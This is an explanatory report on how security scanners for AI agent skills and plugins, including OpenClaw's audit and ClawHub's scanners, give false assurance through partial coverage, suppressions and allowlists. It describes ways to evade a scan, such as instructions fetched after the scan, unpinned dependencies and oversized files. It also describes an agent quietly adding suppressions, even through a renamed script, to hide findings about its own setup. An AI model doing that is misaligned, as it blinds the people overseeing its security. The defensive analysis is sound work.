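# False assurance from partial security scans and suppressed findings in AI tools

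## What a clean scan result says and what it leaves out

A security scanner is a program that checks code, files or settings for possible security problems. Each problem it reports is a finding, and a report with no active findings is a clean result. People rely on clean results when they decide what software to install and, more recently, when they choose add-ons for AI agents. These agents are programs built on a language model that can run commands, edit files and use the internet on a person's behalf.

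Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit dated 2 May, gave a "Pass" and a risk level of "SAFE" to an add-on that helps an agent design a web page. It also noted that the add-on tells the agent to install a software kit, the Stitch SDK, if the computer lacks it. The kit was not part of the audited package. In an earlier audit, on 23 April, Gen Agent Trust Hub had named the outside web page with the installation instructions and described the installation as standard setup. The Hacker News (2026) later reported that a security firm, AIR, had planted the add-on as a test and controlled that page, so AIR could change the instructions after the scan.

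### Skills, registries and scanners

The add-on in this example is a skill, a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an AI agent how to do a task. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the open format, requires only one file, SKILL.md, containing a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. *Agent Skills*, part of Anthropic's Claude documentation, says that Claude loads every skill's name and description at startup, reads the body of SKILL.md when a request matches the description, and opens other files only as the task needs them. When Claude runs a bundled script, it sees only the output, not the code, so it is a poor second check on code that a scanner missed.

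Skills can do a lot of damage. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scan Before You Install* that an agent following a skill uses the file system, the command line and the network with whatever permissions the user has granted. If the user has chosen "always allow" for a command, the agent can run it without asking again.

Many users find skills in a registry, a public catalogue also called a marketplace. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted more than 65,000 listings in June 2026 on ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Most had no stars or comments from users. With so little visible human review, users depend a good deal on the automated scanners.

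Static scanning examines files without running them. The simplest version searches for patterns, such as a command that downloads a file and immediately runs it. A more complex version traces data through the code. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner, for instance, marks text from a web page as untrusted and keeps the mark when the program joins that text to other text. If the combined text reaches a function that runs shell commands, the scanner records a possible problem.

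Pattern matching works less well on prose. For example, a skill might tell an agent to treat commands on a web page as if the user had approved them. That instruction contains no suspicious code, but an agent that obeyed it would let the page's author control it. Model-based scanning uses a language model to check whether the actions requested in the skill's text go beyond what the user authorised. The model can also use context to distinguish a real instruction from the same sentence quoted as an example of what to avoid.

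Several tools combine the two methods, but not always by default. The basic command in Cisco's *Skill Scanner* runs pattern checks plus narrower checks on compiled Python and shell commands. Users must turn on the language model review and the tracing of data through Python files. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, has an option to skip the language model to save time. Two clean results from the same program may therefore involve quite different amounts of checking.

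Neither method observes the skill in use. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of how agents handle malicious skills, gave each scanner the installed files but no record of what the agent did when it ran them. The paper concludes that static analysis can reduce obvious risk but cannot establish that an agent will handle a malicious skill safely.

Run-time behavior matters most when a skill has an external dependency, meaning code or content it needs from outside its own package. *Agent Skills Threat Model*, by the security vendor SafeDep, describes a simple case. A code-formatting skill includes a short, harmless Python script. A comment at the top of the script names a package, halo4, without a version number. When the agent runs the script, a tool called uv reads the comment, downloads the newest halo4 from the public Python registry and runs it. A reviewer finds nothing malicious because nothing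 malicious exists yet. Whoever controls halo4 can publish a harmful version later, and new runs of the skill will use it.

NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks up a skill's dependencies in OSV.dev, a database of known vulnerabilities, and has a fallback for when it is offline. Gandhi and colleagues check the addresses from which a skill installs code, and flag those that use an unencrypted connection or a bare IP address. Neither check would detect a harmful version of a package that its author has yet to publish.

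The size of the gap also depends on where the skill runs. Skills on Anthropic's API have no network access and cannot install packages at run time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. A clean result can therefore cover nearly everything a skill will run on the API, but much less of what it will run in Claude Code.

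### Four reasons for a clean result

A scan may come back clean because nothing is wrong, and this may well be the usual reason. When Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from popular code repositories, only 43 were flagged. But the scan alone cannot show how many of the other 1,544 were sound, and scanner makers generally don't claim that it can. Cisco's documentation states "No findings ≠ no risk" and adds that the tool does not certify security.

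A clean result can also mean that the scanner did not examine the material containing the problem, either because it was in an external dependency or because it was too long. Gandhi and colleagues left 34 skills out of the model-based review because the skills' instruction documents exceeded a limit of 120,000 characters. Those skills still went through the static checks, and the scanner marks such a review as incomplete. Without that mark, the report would look the same as one for a skill that had gone through both the static checks and the model-based review.

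A scan can also come back clean because the scanner examined the material and missed the problem. Xiong and Zhang estimated that, on a small set of ClawHub skills, three scanners caught between about 22% and 61% of the cases that human reviewers thought worth flagging.

It is not always clear whether a scanner missed a problem or never examined it. Some scanners use lightweight static checks to decide which skills a language model should read. Gandhi and colleagues tested two of these, AgentSkillsScanner and SkillSieve, and found that static filters had labelled as safe over 97% of the problem skills the tools missed, before the model-assisted stage. The tools had in a sense examined those skills, but the language model, the part most likely to interpret the instructions correctly, had not. Their own scanner missed one of nine known problems in a hand-checked set, and that miss is also hard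 to classify. A skill manager fetched content during installation, and the content then became standing instructions for the agent. The content was outside the package, though a scanner might in principle have flagged the fetch.

Finally, the scanner may have found the problem, but the finding may have been hidden. Hiding findings can be sensible because many are false alarms, and too many false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to all alerts. Some scanners now hide some findings themselves. Cisco offers an optional second language model that reviews the findings of the other checks and removes those it classifies as false positives. Gandhi and colleagues use a similar step, which cut the share of harmless skills wrongly flagged from 33.5% to 4.6% in one of their tests. Their step also discards possible problems when the verifying model is uncertain, so a missing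 finding does not always mean that the model ruled out a problem.

### Exclusions, suppressions and allowlists

An exclusion is a rule that keeps files, dependencies or kinds of problem out of a scan. *Skills for enterprise* lists several exclusions in the scanning service Anthropic offers to organisations. The service does not scan skills uploaded through the API, skills an organisation already had when it turned scanning on, or any skills in organisations with certain data-handling arrangements. Because these skills are not scanned, no log contains findings about them.

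A suppression hides a finding that the scanner has made or would make, typically through a code comment that makes the scanner ignore a particular line. Somebody has usually looked at the problem, or at least at the warning, and judged it acceptable. Even if that judgment was right at the time, later changes to the surrounding code may have made it wrong.

An allowlist is a list of items or actions that are permitted without a further check. The skill format has an experimental allowlist field, where an author lists tools that are pre-approved for the skill to use. An allowlist doesn't always affect a scan, since it may only govern what the agent can do afterwards. It acts as an exclusion if the scanner applies it before examining an item, and as a suppression if the scanner applies it when deciding what to report. Anthropic also lets an organisation's owners allow some skills that failed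 its scan, so a skill can be in use despite a known finding.

Coverage is the share of the relevant material that a scanner examined, and a completion rate is the share of items for which it returned any result. Some papers call both of them coverage. Xiong and Zhang give coverage of 97% to 99% for the three ClawHub scanners, but this is a completion rate, the share of listings with a readable status. The "source coverage" of about 98% for each scanner in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) is also a completion rate. Koc and colleagues note that none of the three scanners fully observes what a skill does when it runs.

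Completion rates are popular partly because they are easy to count. Measuring coverage would require a list of everything a skill will eventually run, and no such list exists at the time of the scan for a skill that fetches its instructions from a web page. Even an incomplete scan can look clean. When comparing the scanners, Koc and colleagues grouped missing, outdated and failed results with clean ones as "non-positive". They disclose this and warn that "not positive" does not mean a person has confirmed the skill to be clean. A user who sees only that a skill has no warnings does not get that explanation.

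### How much a clean result should change the odds

A short calculation shows how these causes combine. Let p be the share of items that are harmful before anyone scans them, and let t be the scanner's specificity, the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged. Let e be the chance that a harmful item produces a visible finding. The chance that an item is harmful after a clean result is then

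p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)t]

The top line counts harmful items that come back clean. The bottom line adds the harmless items that come back clean. For a harmful item to produce a visible finding, the scanner has to examine the harmful part, recognise it, and report it without suppression, which gives

e = c × s × (1 − u)

Here c is the chance that the scanner examined the harmful part, s is its sensitivity (the share of problems it flags in the material it examines), and u is the share of true findings that are suppressed.

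In a hypothetical set of 1,000 skills, 10% are harmful, and the scanner has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It leaves 855 of the 900 harmless skills unflagged.

| Invented scenario | Harmful skills flagged | Harmful skills with a clean result | Chance of harm after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage, no suppression | 80 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Half coverage, no suppression | 40 | 60 | 6.6% |
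| Half coverage, a quarter of true findings suppressed | 30 | 70 | 7.6% |

With full coverage, a clean result cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 2.3%. With half coverage, it cuts the chance by only about a third, and three times as many harmful skills get through as with full coverage. Suppression adds little risk in the last row because the scanner had fewer true findings to suppress. With full coverage, suppressing a quarter of the true findings would raise the chance of harm from 2.3% to about 4.5%. A user who sees only the clean result can't tell which of these situations applies.

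The calculation holds t fixed, although a scanner that reads half as much will probably also raise fewer false alarms. If half coverage also halved the false alarms, the figure in the second row would be 6.4% instead of 6.6%, so this simplification makes little difference here.

It also treats the factors as independent, which is more doubtful. An attacker can choose where to put the harmful part. If it is on an outside web page, c may be close to zero even when the scanner has read every file in the package. If all the harmful skills worked this way and the scanner still flagged 5% of the harmless ones, a clean result would leave the chance of harm at about 10.5%, slightly higher than before the scan. Suppressions can also be uneven, since a rule that hides a quarter of all true findings may hide every finding of one kind.

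### False assurance

False assurance is confidence beyond what a result supports. In the half-coverage example, the chance of harm after a clean result is 6.6%, so a user who believed it was about 2% would be falsely assured. Another user who treated the same partial result as a weak hint and read the scripts before installing anything would not be.

Showing that false assurance exists requires evidence about both the scanner and the reader. Evidence about the scanner includes its coverage, its error rates and any suppressed findings. Evidence about the reader has to come from what people believed or did when they saw the result, ideally compared with people who saw no result or one that stated what the scanner had skipped. Installation counts are weak evidence because people might have installed the same skill without any scan.

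How a product presents a clean result may also matter. Anthropic says that in its scanning service for organisations, a skill that passes installs normally with no extra message, while one that Claude could not fully verify carries a caution banner that the user has to acknowledge. Some users may take the absence of a banner as a sign of safety, and others may never think about it. The scanner's design does not show which reaction is more common.

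## The OpenClaw security audit: file limits, allowlists and accepted findings

OpenClaw, the open-source agent served by the ClawHub registry, runs on the user's own computer. Users send it tasks, such as managing email, through messaging apps like WhatsApp and Telegram. It launched in November 2025 and grew quickly, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

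Besides skills, users can install plugins, which are code that adds features to OpenClaw. A plugin runs inside the OpenClaw process, and GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a security advisory, notes that OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code. A harmful plugin could therefore do roughly anything OpenClaw can.

The `openclaw security audit` command checks an OpenClaw installation for weak points. The developers have documented which files it does not read and how users can hide its findings.

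### The plain audit and the deep audit

The plain audit reads settings, file permissions and installation records. Many of its checks concern the Gateway, the process that links the messaging apps to the agent. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists the possible findings, each with an identifier and a severity of "info", "warn" or "critical". For example, the audit reports a critical finding if other users of the computer can modify OpenClaw's stored data, and a warning if the Gateway password has fewer than 24 characters.

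The deep audit, run with `--deep`, also scans plugin and skill code and tests the running Gateway. OpenClaw added the code scanner in version 2026.2.6 in February 2026, according to HEAL Security's *OpenClaw v2026.2.6 Released* (2026). The scanner searches for patterns such as disguised code, cryptocurrency mining, and code that both reads stored credentials and sends data over the network.

OpenClaw's *security*, the code change that introduced the scanner, includes a test with a fake plugin that downloads a script from a website and immediately runs it. The test requires the deep audit to report a critical finding and the plain audit to report no code finding. The plain audit does not scan plugin code, so a clean result from it is no evidence about that code.

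A user could easily miss this. The October 2026 text of OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the command's reference page, describes the deep audit as adding live Gateway checks and any security checks that plugins supply, but omits the code scans. In an earlier version of the command's source code, the help text for `--deep` mentioned only the Gateway test. That version did suggest the deep audit near the top of each report, but a suggestion to "run deeper" is much weaker than a statement that the audit has not examined any plugin code.

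### What the deep audit leaves unread

The deep audit has three documented limits:

- It checks up to 500 source files in each plugin or skill.
- It skips any file larger than 1 MiB, or about a million bytes.
- It stops looking for files after 100,000 directory entries, and entries that it excludes from the scan count towards this total.

Limits like these keep a huge or badly made package from stalling the audit. Most small plugins probably fall well within them, but the audit would check at most a quarter of the files in a plugin with 2,000 source files.

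The scanner gives priority to a plugin's declared entry files, the ones OpenClaw loads first. This stops an attacker from pushing an entry file out of the scan by adding hundreds of harmless files. The other files that the entry file loads can still be pushed out this way, and the documentation lists no exemption from the size limit for entry files. Legitimate plugins can exceed that limit too, since developers often combine a program and its libraries into one large file before publishing it.

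When the scan reaches its limit, the audit issues a warning whose identifier ends in `scan_truncated`. OpenClaw explains that the warning means some files went unchecked, not that the scan found dangerous code, and recommends reviewing the remaining files by hand. A user who thinks the warning reports dangerous code may remove a harmless plugin, while one who ignores it may trust files that were never scanned.

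This warning improves on the first version of the scanner, which reported a scan that failed outright but not one that stopped at a limit. If the files it did read contained nothing suspicious, the result was clean.

The warning may still not appear when a single file exceeds 1 MiB. The catalogue ties it to the scan's "file or traversal budget", which clearly covers the limits on the number of files and directory entries but may not cover file size. If it doesn't, a plugin could keep its harmful code in one oversized file and still get a clean result. Users who care about a particular plugin should check its file sizes themselves.

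A separate check looks for skills whose main file is a link to somewhere outside the agent's workspace. It has its own limits of 2,000 skill files and 40,000 directory visits, and its own truncation warning, which also covers folders the audit could not read.

#### Third-party packages

JavaScript plugins usually depend on packages by other authors, which the package manager npm places in a folder called `node_modules`. The original scanner skipped this folder and hidden folders. The audit scanned a file in these folders only if the plugin declared it as an entry file, and then warned the user about the file's unusual location.

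The current catalogue still has the warning about entry files in `node_modules` and still mentions excluded entries without listing them, so the exclusion seems to remain in place. The deep audit may read a declared entry file in `node_modules`, but it does not generally scan installed third-party packages.

There are good reasons to skip dependencies. A few of them can bring in thousands of files, which would quickly use up the 500-file limit. Many libraries also run commands or use the network for ordinary purposes, so scanning them would produce many false alarms. But a plugin's dependencies run with the same access as the plugin, so a harmful package can do as much damage as harmful code in the plugin itself.

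The scanner gives a truncation warning when it hits a limit, but no warning when it skips `node_modules`, because it skips that directory by design. A plugin with ten files of its own and 3,000 files of dependencies could therefore get a clean result after the scanner had read only the ten.

The plain audit checks some npm installation records for plugins and warns if a record does not specify an exact version, lacks the data needed to verify the download, or no longer matches the installed version. These checks help show whether a package has changed, but would not reveal that the recorded version was harmful from the start.

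#### Limits of pattern matching

Early versions of the scanner read only JavaScript and TypeScript files, so they ignored Python scripts and the prose instructions in SKILL.md. The scanner can also miss problems in the files it reads.

Even within JavaScript, what pattern matching detects depends on how the author wrote the code. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes list a fix for detecting "aliased child-process execution", which means running another program through a renamed function. The fix suggests that earlier versions could miss at least some plugins that did this, even with full coverage.

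### How a user accepts a finding

Some findings are accurate but describe behavior the user intended. For instance, a user may want a plugin to run shell commands and not want a critical finding about it in every report. OpenClaw lets users suppress such findings through a list of rules in its settings.

Each rule must name the exact identifier of a check. It can also require certain words in the finding's title or detail, regardless of capitalization. The documented example includes a reason for accepting the finding. When a finding matches a rule, the audit removes it from the summary counts and the list of active findings, but keeps it under `suppressedFindings` in the JSON output, a format meant mainly for other programs.

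The audit also adds a notice, `security.audit.suppressions.active`, whenever the settings contain suppressions, and users cannot suppress it. A report with suppressions is therefore never empty, although it may contain no warnings or critical findings.

How much a rule hides depends on how narrowly the user writes it. Suppose a user has a plugin called "backup" that runs a shell command to copy files. The deep audit reports it under the identifier `plugins.code_safety`, and the user accepts the finding. A broad rule would contain only that identifier, while a narrower rule would also require the plugin's name in the finding's title. The table shows how each rule would handle three later events, assuming that findings keep the first scanner's format.

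| Later event | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user installs another plugin, which sends stored credentials to a website | Hidden | Reported |
| An update makes "backup" itself send stored credentials to a website | Hidden | Hidden |
| The scan of "backup" reaches the 500-file limit | Reported | Reported |

The first row shows why the broad rule is risky. The user meant to accept one plugin, but the rule hides code findings about every plugin, including those installed later.

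In the second row, even the narrow rule fails. The original scanner combined all of a plugin's critical problems into one finding, with the same title however many there were. A rule that matches the title would keep hiding that finding after the update. The user could also require the words "Found 1 critical issue" in the detail, so that a second problem would change the count and bring the finding back. But if an update replaced the harmless command with a harmful one, the count would still be one and the finding would stay hidden.

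The third row has a better result because a truncated scan has its own identifier, and suppression rules match identifiers exactly. But a user can also suppress the truncation warning. OpenClaw would still have read only part of the plugin, and the only active sign of a problem would be the general notice that suppressions exist.

The example rule in the documentation may have a similar weakness. It accepts a finding whose detail includes "Enabled extension plugins: gbrain", and rules have no way to exclude additional text. If the audit lists several plugins on that line, the rule would still match after the user enabled another plugin listed after gbrain.

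OpenClaw avoids this problem for settings it labels dangerous by reporting each one as a separate finding, so a user can accept one without hiding the rest. This works only if the user's rule includes text that identifies the particular setting, because a rule with only the shared identifier would match all of them.

### Whether the notice is prominent enough

The notice about suppressions has the severity "info", the lowest of three levels. In OpenClaw's earlier source code, the report began with counts of critical, warning and info findings, then listed the findings in that order, with the info findings under a heading in a muted colour. That layout would put the notice near the end, but this version predates suppressions, so the layout may have changed.

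This is probably enough for someone who wrote the rules and reads the whole report. It is less suitable for someone who has taken over another person's installation, because the notice has the same severity whether the rules hide a minor warning or five critical findings.

Automated checks are a bigger concern. The reference page gives two sample commands for JSON output. One prints only the summary counts, where the notice would just add one to the info count. OpenClaw also has an info finding that summarises the installation's exposure, so an info count above zero would not be surprising. The other command lists only critical findings. If the user had suppressed every critical finding, it would print nothing, and anyone relying on it would see no sign of the suppressions.

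A better summary would count suppressed findings by severity, as in "0 critical, 2 critical suppressed". That would be hard to misread, and OpenClaw already keeps the data needed to produce it. But no one has published a test of how OpenClaw users read the current notice, so the case for changing it is based on its design rather than on observed mistakes.

### When an agent changes the suppressions

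An OpenClaw agent can run shell commands that edit OpenClaw's settings, so it could suppress findings about its own installation. It might do this because it misunderstood a request to "fix the security warnings", or because it followed instructions on a malicious web page.

In June 2026, the *Security* reference page supplied with OpenClaw 2026.6.9 treated it as a special risk when an agent used a shell command to add or remove suppressions. The user had to approve the command, except in trusted automation that already had full permission to run commands without asking. The July text kept both the requirement and the exception.

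By October, the page no longer included the requirement. According to OpenClaw, commands that change suppressions now "follow the ordinary exec approval policy", so the same rules apply to them as to any other shell command. OpenClaw also states that inspecting a command's text is not a protection boundary for changes to settings.

A check on a command's text might recognise one that names the suppression setting, but an agent could instead write a script that edits the settings file, give it an unrelated name and run it. The command that runs the script would not mention suppressions. Anyone who relied on the June wording as a firm barrier was therefore expecting more than text inspection can provide.

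Even so, the change may have removed some useful protection. A special prompt could catch an agent that changed suppressions openly and by mistake, even if it could not stop a determined attacker. The change most affects users whose settings allow some commands automatically, because one of those commands may be able to edit the settings file. Users who approve every command individually should still see a prompt, and the exception already covered those who give the agent full permission without prompts.

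#### An allowlist that checked only the program

Those automatic approvals have also had problems. OpenClaw users can keep an allowlist of programs that the agent may run without asking. A rule on the list can restrict the program's arguments, the extra words that tell it what to do. For example, a user might allow a file-copying program to copy files only into one backup folder.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-53853* (2026), an advisory dated 18 June, describes a flaw in these rules. On Linux and macOS, affected versions of OpenClaw checked the program but ignored the restriction on its arguments. In the example, the agent could have copied files anywhere without a prompt. The advisory rates the flaw's severity as 7.1 out of 10, or "high". OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.12, before the June documentation appeared.

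Like hidden audit findings, this flaw created a mismatch between what a user could see and what the software did. A person reviewing the settings would have found a narrow rule and reasonably concluded that it was in force. An audit that only reads settings can likewise confirm that a restriction exists, but not that OpenClaw enforces it.

The advisory also calls command approvals "best-effort guardrails". They are not designed to account for everything a command may load or run. The August release notes describe a stricter system in which a reusable approval can be limited to exact arguments and a particular folder, and OpenClaw, before running a reviewed script, checks that it has not changed. As with a scanned skill, the script's dependencies can still change afterwards.

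### What remains for the user to check

OpenClaw discloses suppressed findings more fully than gaps in scan coverage. A suppressed finding leaves a notice and a full record in the JSON output, so another person can later dispute the decision. Skipped third-party packages leave no comparable record, and a plain audit produces no finding to show that the code scan didn't run. In either case, a user can get a report without warnings that reveals little about the code that will run.

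The audit does handle failed checks well. It gives a separate warning when a code scan cannot finish, a Gateway test fails or the audit cannot fully read a messaging account's settings. Without these warnings, the failures would look like clean results.

The scan that runs when users install a plugin has had a different weakness. Originally, it only issued warnings and never blocked the installation. OSV's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) later classed part of this behaviour as a vulnerability: before version 2026.3.31, a failed scan did not stop a plugin from being installed. To exploit it, an attacker needed the user to continue despite a visible warning, so the user's mistake would be ignoring a warning rather than trusting a clean result.

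More recent versions prompt the user to review the permissions an external plugin requests, and prompt again if an update requests more. OpenClaw notes that the safety of the code still depends partly on code review. To check an important plugin, a user would need to run the deep audit, look for truncation warnings, read the suppressed findings in the JSON output, and check the packages in `node_modules` separately. The user would also need to review old suppressions, because the documented rules have no expiry date and can still apply after an update replaces the plugin version the user accepted.

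## ClawHub: three scanners and what their verdicts missed

OpenClaw's audit command examines skills and plugins that a user has already installed. ClawHub scans skills when their authors publish them and shows the results to anyone considering installing them. In the first half of 2026 it used three scanners: VirusTotal, a static analyser and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. Researchers have since compared the three across tens of thousands of skills and checked a small sample by hand.

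### What each scanner examines

VirusTotal scans files with about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against records of known malicious sites. The engines mostly recognise malware that has already been identified. VirusTotal's results for skills also draw on Code Insight, a feature that uses a language model to read a whole skill package and summarise what it does. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal in February 2026, it said that skills with a "benign" verdict from Code Insight would be approved automatically and that downloads of skills with a "malicious" verdict would be blocked immediately.

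VirusTotal (2026) described a ClawHub user, "hightower6eu", whose skills looked legitimate but delivered malware. By early February, its Code Insight scanner had analysed 314 skills from that account.

The static analyser searches a skill's text and code for risky patterns. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, list its most common findings: code that runs other programs in dangerous ways (1,428 skills), code that reads credentials from the computer's environment (1,298), and passwords or keys written directly into files (1,219). The analyser can't determine whether the behaviour it flags is justified. For example, a skill that updates a calendar and one that steals the calendar password may both read the same credential.

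SkillSpector adds a language model to its pattern checks. It examines a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, and reports when the skill has more authority than it needs or does things its description doesn't mention. Many of its findings concern risk rather than wrongdoing. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that uses the user's existing login to copy meeting notes to their computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, and ClawHub rated it clean. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the skill's description discloses what it does and a user should still know how much access it has.

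### From three results to one verdict

A separate program, ClawScan, produces ClawHub's verdict. As OpenClaw explained in June 2026, an OpenAI Codex agent receives the results of the three scanners, along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. The agent can label a skill clean despite scanner findings, or suspicious or malicious when no scanner flagged it. On an audit page dated 7 May, ClawHub (2026) gives the static analysis result as "No suspicious patterns detected" and states that ClawScan "does not execute the skill or run runtime probes".

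"Suspicious" is a broad label that means a user should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this label, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices. It does what it claims, but it also accepts commands through Telegram and a local channel, without clear access control or adequate disclosure.

Users see a simplified version of the result. OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the guide to ClawHub's audit pages, defines "Pass" as no visible issue above low risk. ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings out of the public summary, so a skill can pass with findings that its users never see.

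The set of scanners has also changed, and the available studies measured the earlier one. Later versions of the guide add A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent, and the latest version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* no longer lists VirusTotal. A.I.G 0.2.1 cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent releases a fix. This may annoy skill authors, but it is safer than giving a clean result to a file the scanner couldn't read.

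### How often the scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues collected scanner results for 67,453 skills on 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, and in 81.9% of those cases only one did. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

The scanners disagree partly because they flag skills at very different rates. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. At those rates, most of SkillSpector's flags can't overlap with the other scanners' flags. Of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, 26,527 were flagged by SkillSpector.

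Koc and colleagues measure the overlap between two scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The highest overlap for any pair was 10.4%, between static analysis and SkillSpector. Given how many skills each flagged, that overlap could not have exceeded 13.5%, because SkillSpector flagged far more skills than static analysis did. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so these two scanners agree more than the 10.4% suggests. VirusTotal and static analysis disagree more clearly. They flag at similar rates, so their overlap could have reached 85%, but it was 6.5%.

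The pattern also depends on ClawScan's verdict:

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. Koc and colleagues explain that malware usually sits in bundled code, which antivirus engines scan, whereas SkillSpector focuses on instructions and declared capabilities.

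That is plausible, but grouping missing and failed results with clean ones may also play a part. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, and the breakdown by verdict doesn't separate these from those it examined and passed. If many of the malicious skills were among those 1,247, the 6.8% would partly reflect how often SkillSpector returned a usable result.

#### Why these are not accuracy rates

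VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawScan judged malicious. This is not VirusTotal's detection rate for malicious skills, because ClawScan receives VirusTotal's result before it reaches a verdict. If VirusTotal wrongly reported ten harmless skills as malware and ClawScan accepted those reports, all ten would enter the malicious group and count as VirusTotal successes. Malware that both programs missed would not be in the group, so it wouldn't count against either of them.

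SkillSpector and ClawScan both use language models, so when they agree they may be making the same mistake. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and call the verdicts a "silver standard", meaning automated labels that no person has confirmed. They say people have confirmed that some of the skills are malicious, but they did not release those labels.

A few malicious verdicts also depend on policy. One skill openly promotes ways for an automated browser to get past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. A registry may reasonably refuse to distribute it, but there is little reason for an antivirus engine to flag it as malware. The study is good evidence that the three scanners respond to different things, but it can't show which of them is right when they differ.

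### What human reviewers would have flagged

Xiong and Zhang supplied some of the missing human judgment. They first compared scanner results for ClawHub's June 2026 listings. All three scanners returned usable results for 61,990 listings and disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of them.

Xiong and Zhang do not name one of the three scanners, calling it only "the LLM scanner". It flagged a little over a third of listings. SkillSpector, the obvious candidate, flagged almost half in Koc and colleagues' data, so it's safer not to merge the two sets of figures.

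For the human audit, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose files they could reproduce exactly, so they kept only the 276 listings whose latest version matched a complete copy in an archive from March. Of these, 122 had been flagged by at least one scanner. They sampled 180 skills, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged. Two reviewers, with seven and five years of experience, judged every skill without seeing the scanner results, settled disagreements by discussion, and flagged 69 of the 180.

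A flag from the reviewers meant that a skill raised a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, that warranted human review. It did not mean the skill was malicious. The reviewers did not flag a skill for powerful capabilities alone if it disclosed them and had adequate safeguards.

Xiong and Zhang then weighted the sample to represent the pool of 276. The table gives their rates, and figures marked "about" are calculated from those rates. The last row counts a skill as flagged if any of the three scanners flagged it.

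| Scanner | Completion rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unflagged skills that reviewers would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 99.42% | 61.06% | 81.28% | about 23% |
| Static analysis | 97.80% | 21.67% | 95.38% | about 34% |
| VirusTotal | 97.19% | 25.11% | 84.54% | about 36% |
| All three together | 95.11% | about 65% | about 69% | 24.16% |

The completion rates are all above 95%, but they don't measure detection. VirusTotal returned a usable result for 97% of listings. Reviewers thought about 39% of the skills in the pool were worth flagging, and VirusTotal flagged only a quarter of those. Among skills with a clean VirusTotal result, the share worth flagging was still 36%.

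In the last row, using all three scanners raised sensitivity by about four percentage points and lowered specificity by about twelve compared with the LLM scanner alone. Skills that all three scanners passed were about as likely to merit a flag as skills that the LLM scanner passed. Differences this small could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the LLM scanner's sensitivity runs from 53% to 70%. Still, the audit gives no evidence that a skill was much safer to install when the other two scanners also passed it.

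This comparison puts VirusTotal at a disadvantage because its engines scan for malware, and most of the concerns that warrant human review probably aren't malware. The 25% therefore doesn't measure how much malware VirusTotal catches.

The pool also does not represent the registry, because it excludes every skill published or updated since March. The audit provides no basis for multiplying 24% by the 37,842 listings that no scanner flagged, which would give about 9,000 skills in need of review.

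### Tests on known malicious skills

A benchmark with known answers avoids the problem of automated verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, combined public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They used it to test SkillSpector, Cisco's Skill Scanner and SkillFortify, but not VirusTotal. Of the three scanners tested, only SkillSpector belonged to ClawHub's set.

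The verdicts depend on how the scanners were configured. Wang and colleagues gave each scanner only the SKILL.md file, not the package's scripts or other files, and used no cloud-based language models. They set in advance how serious a result had to be to count as a detection.

| Scanner | Configuration | Result that counted as a detection | Completion rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
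| Cisco | Local static, bytecode, command and behavioral checks | High or critical severity | 99.98% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| SkillFortify | Offline mode | Medium severity or above | 99.99% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| SkillSpector | Static checks only, language model off | "Do not install" | 100% | 3.3% | 0.2% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that a scanner flagged, or 100% minus its specificity. Cisco's scanner ran with an older version of a pattern-matching library than it requires, which may have affected its score.

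These figures don't show how SkillSpector performs on ClawHub, where it uses a language model and milder findings also count. The threshold for counting a finding as a detection makes a large difference. When Wang and colleagues included SkillSpector's "caution" results, its sensitivity rose to 15.1% and its false-positive rate to 4.2%. Including Cisco's medium-severity findings doubled its sensitivity to 12.7%, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

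The test does show that a scanner can complete its scans and still miss most malicious skills. Only three of 29,220 scans failed, although every scan left out the skill's scripts. SkillSpector completed all of its scans but missed almost 97% of the malicious skills. In this collection, 77% of skills were malicious, and a clean result from SkillSpector or Cisco would have lowered the probability that a skill was malicious by about one percentage point at most.

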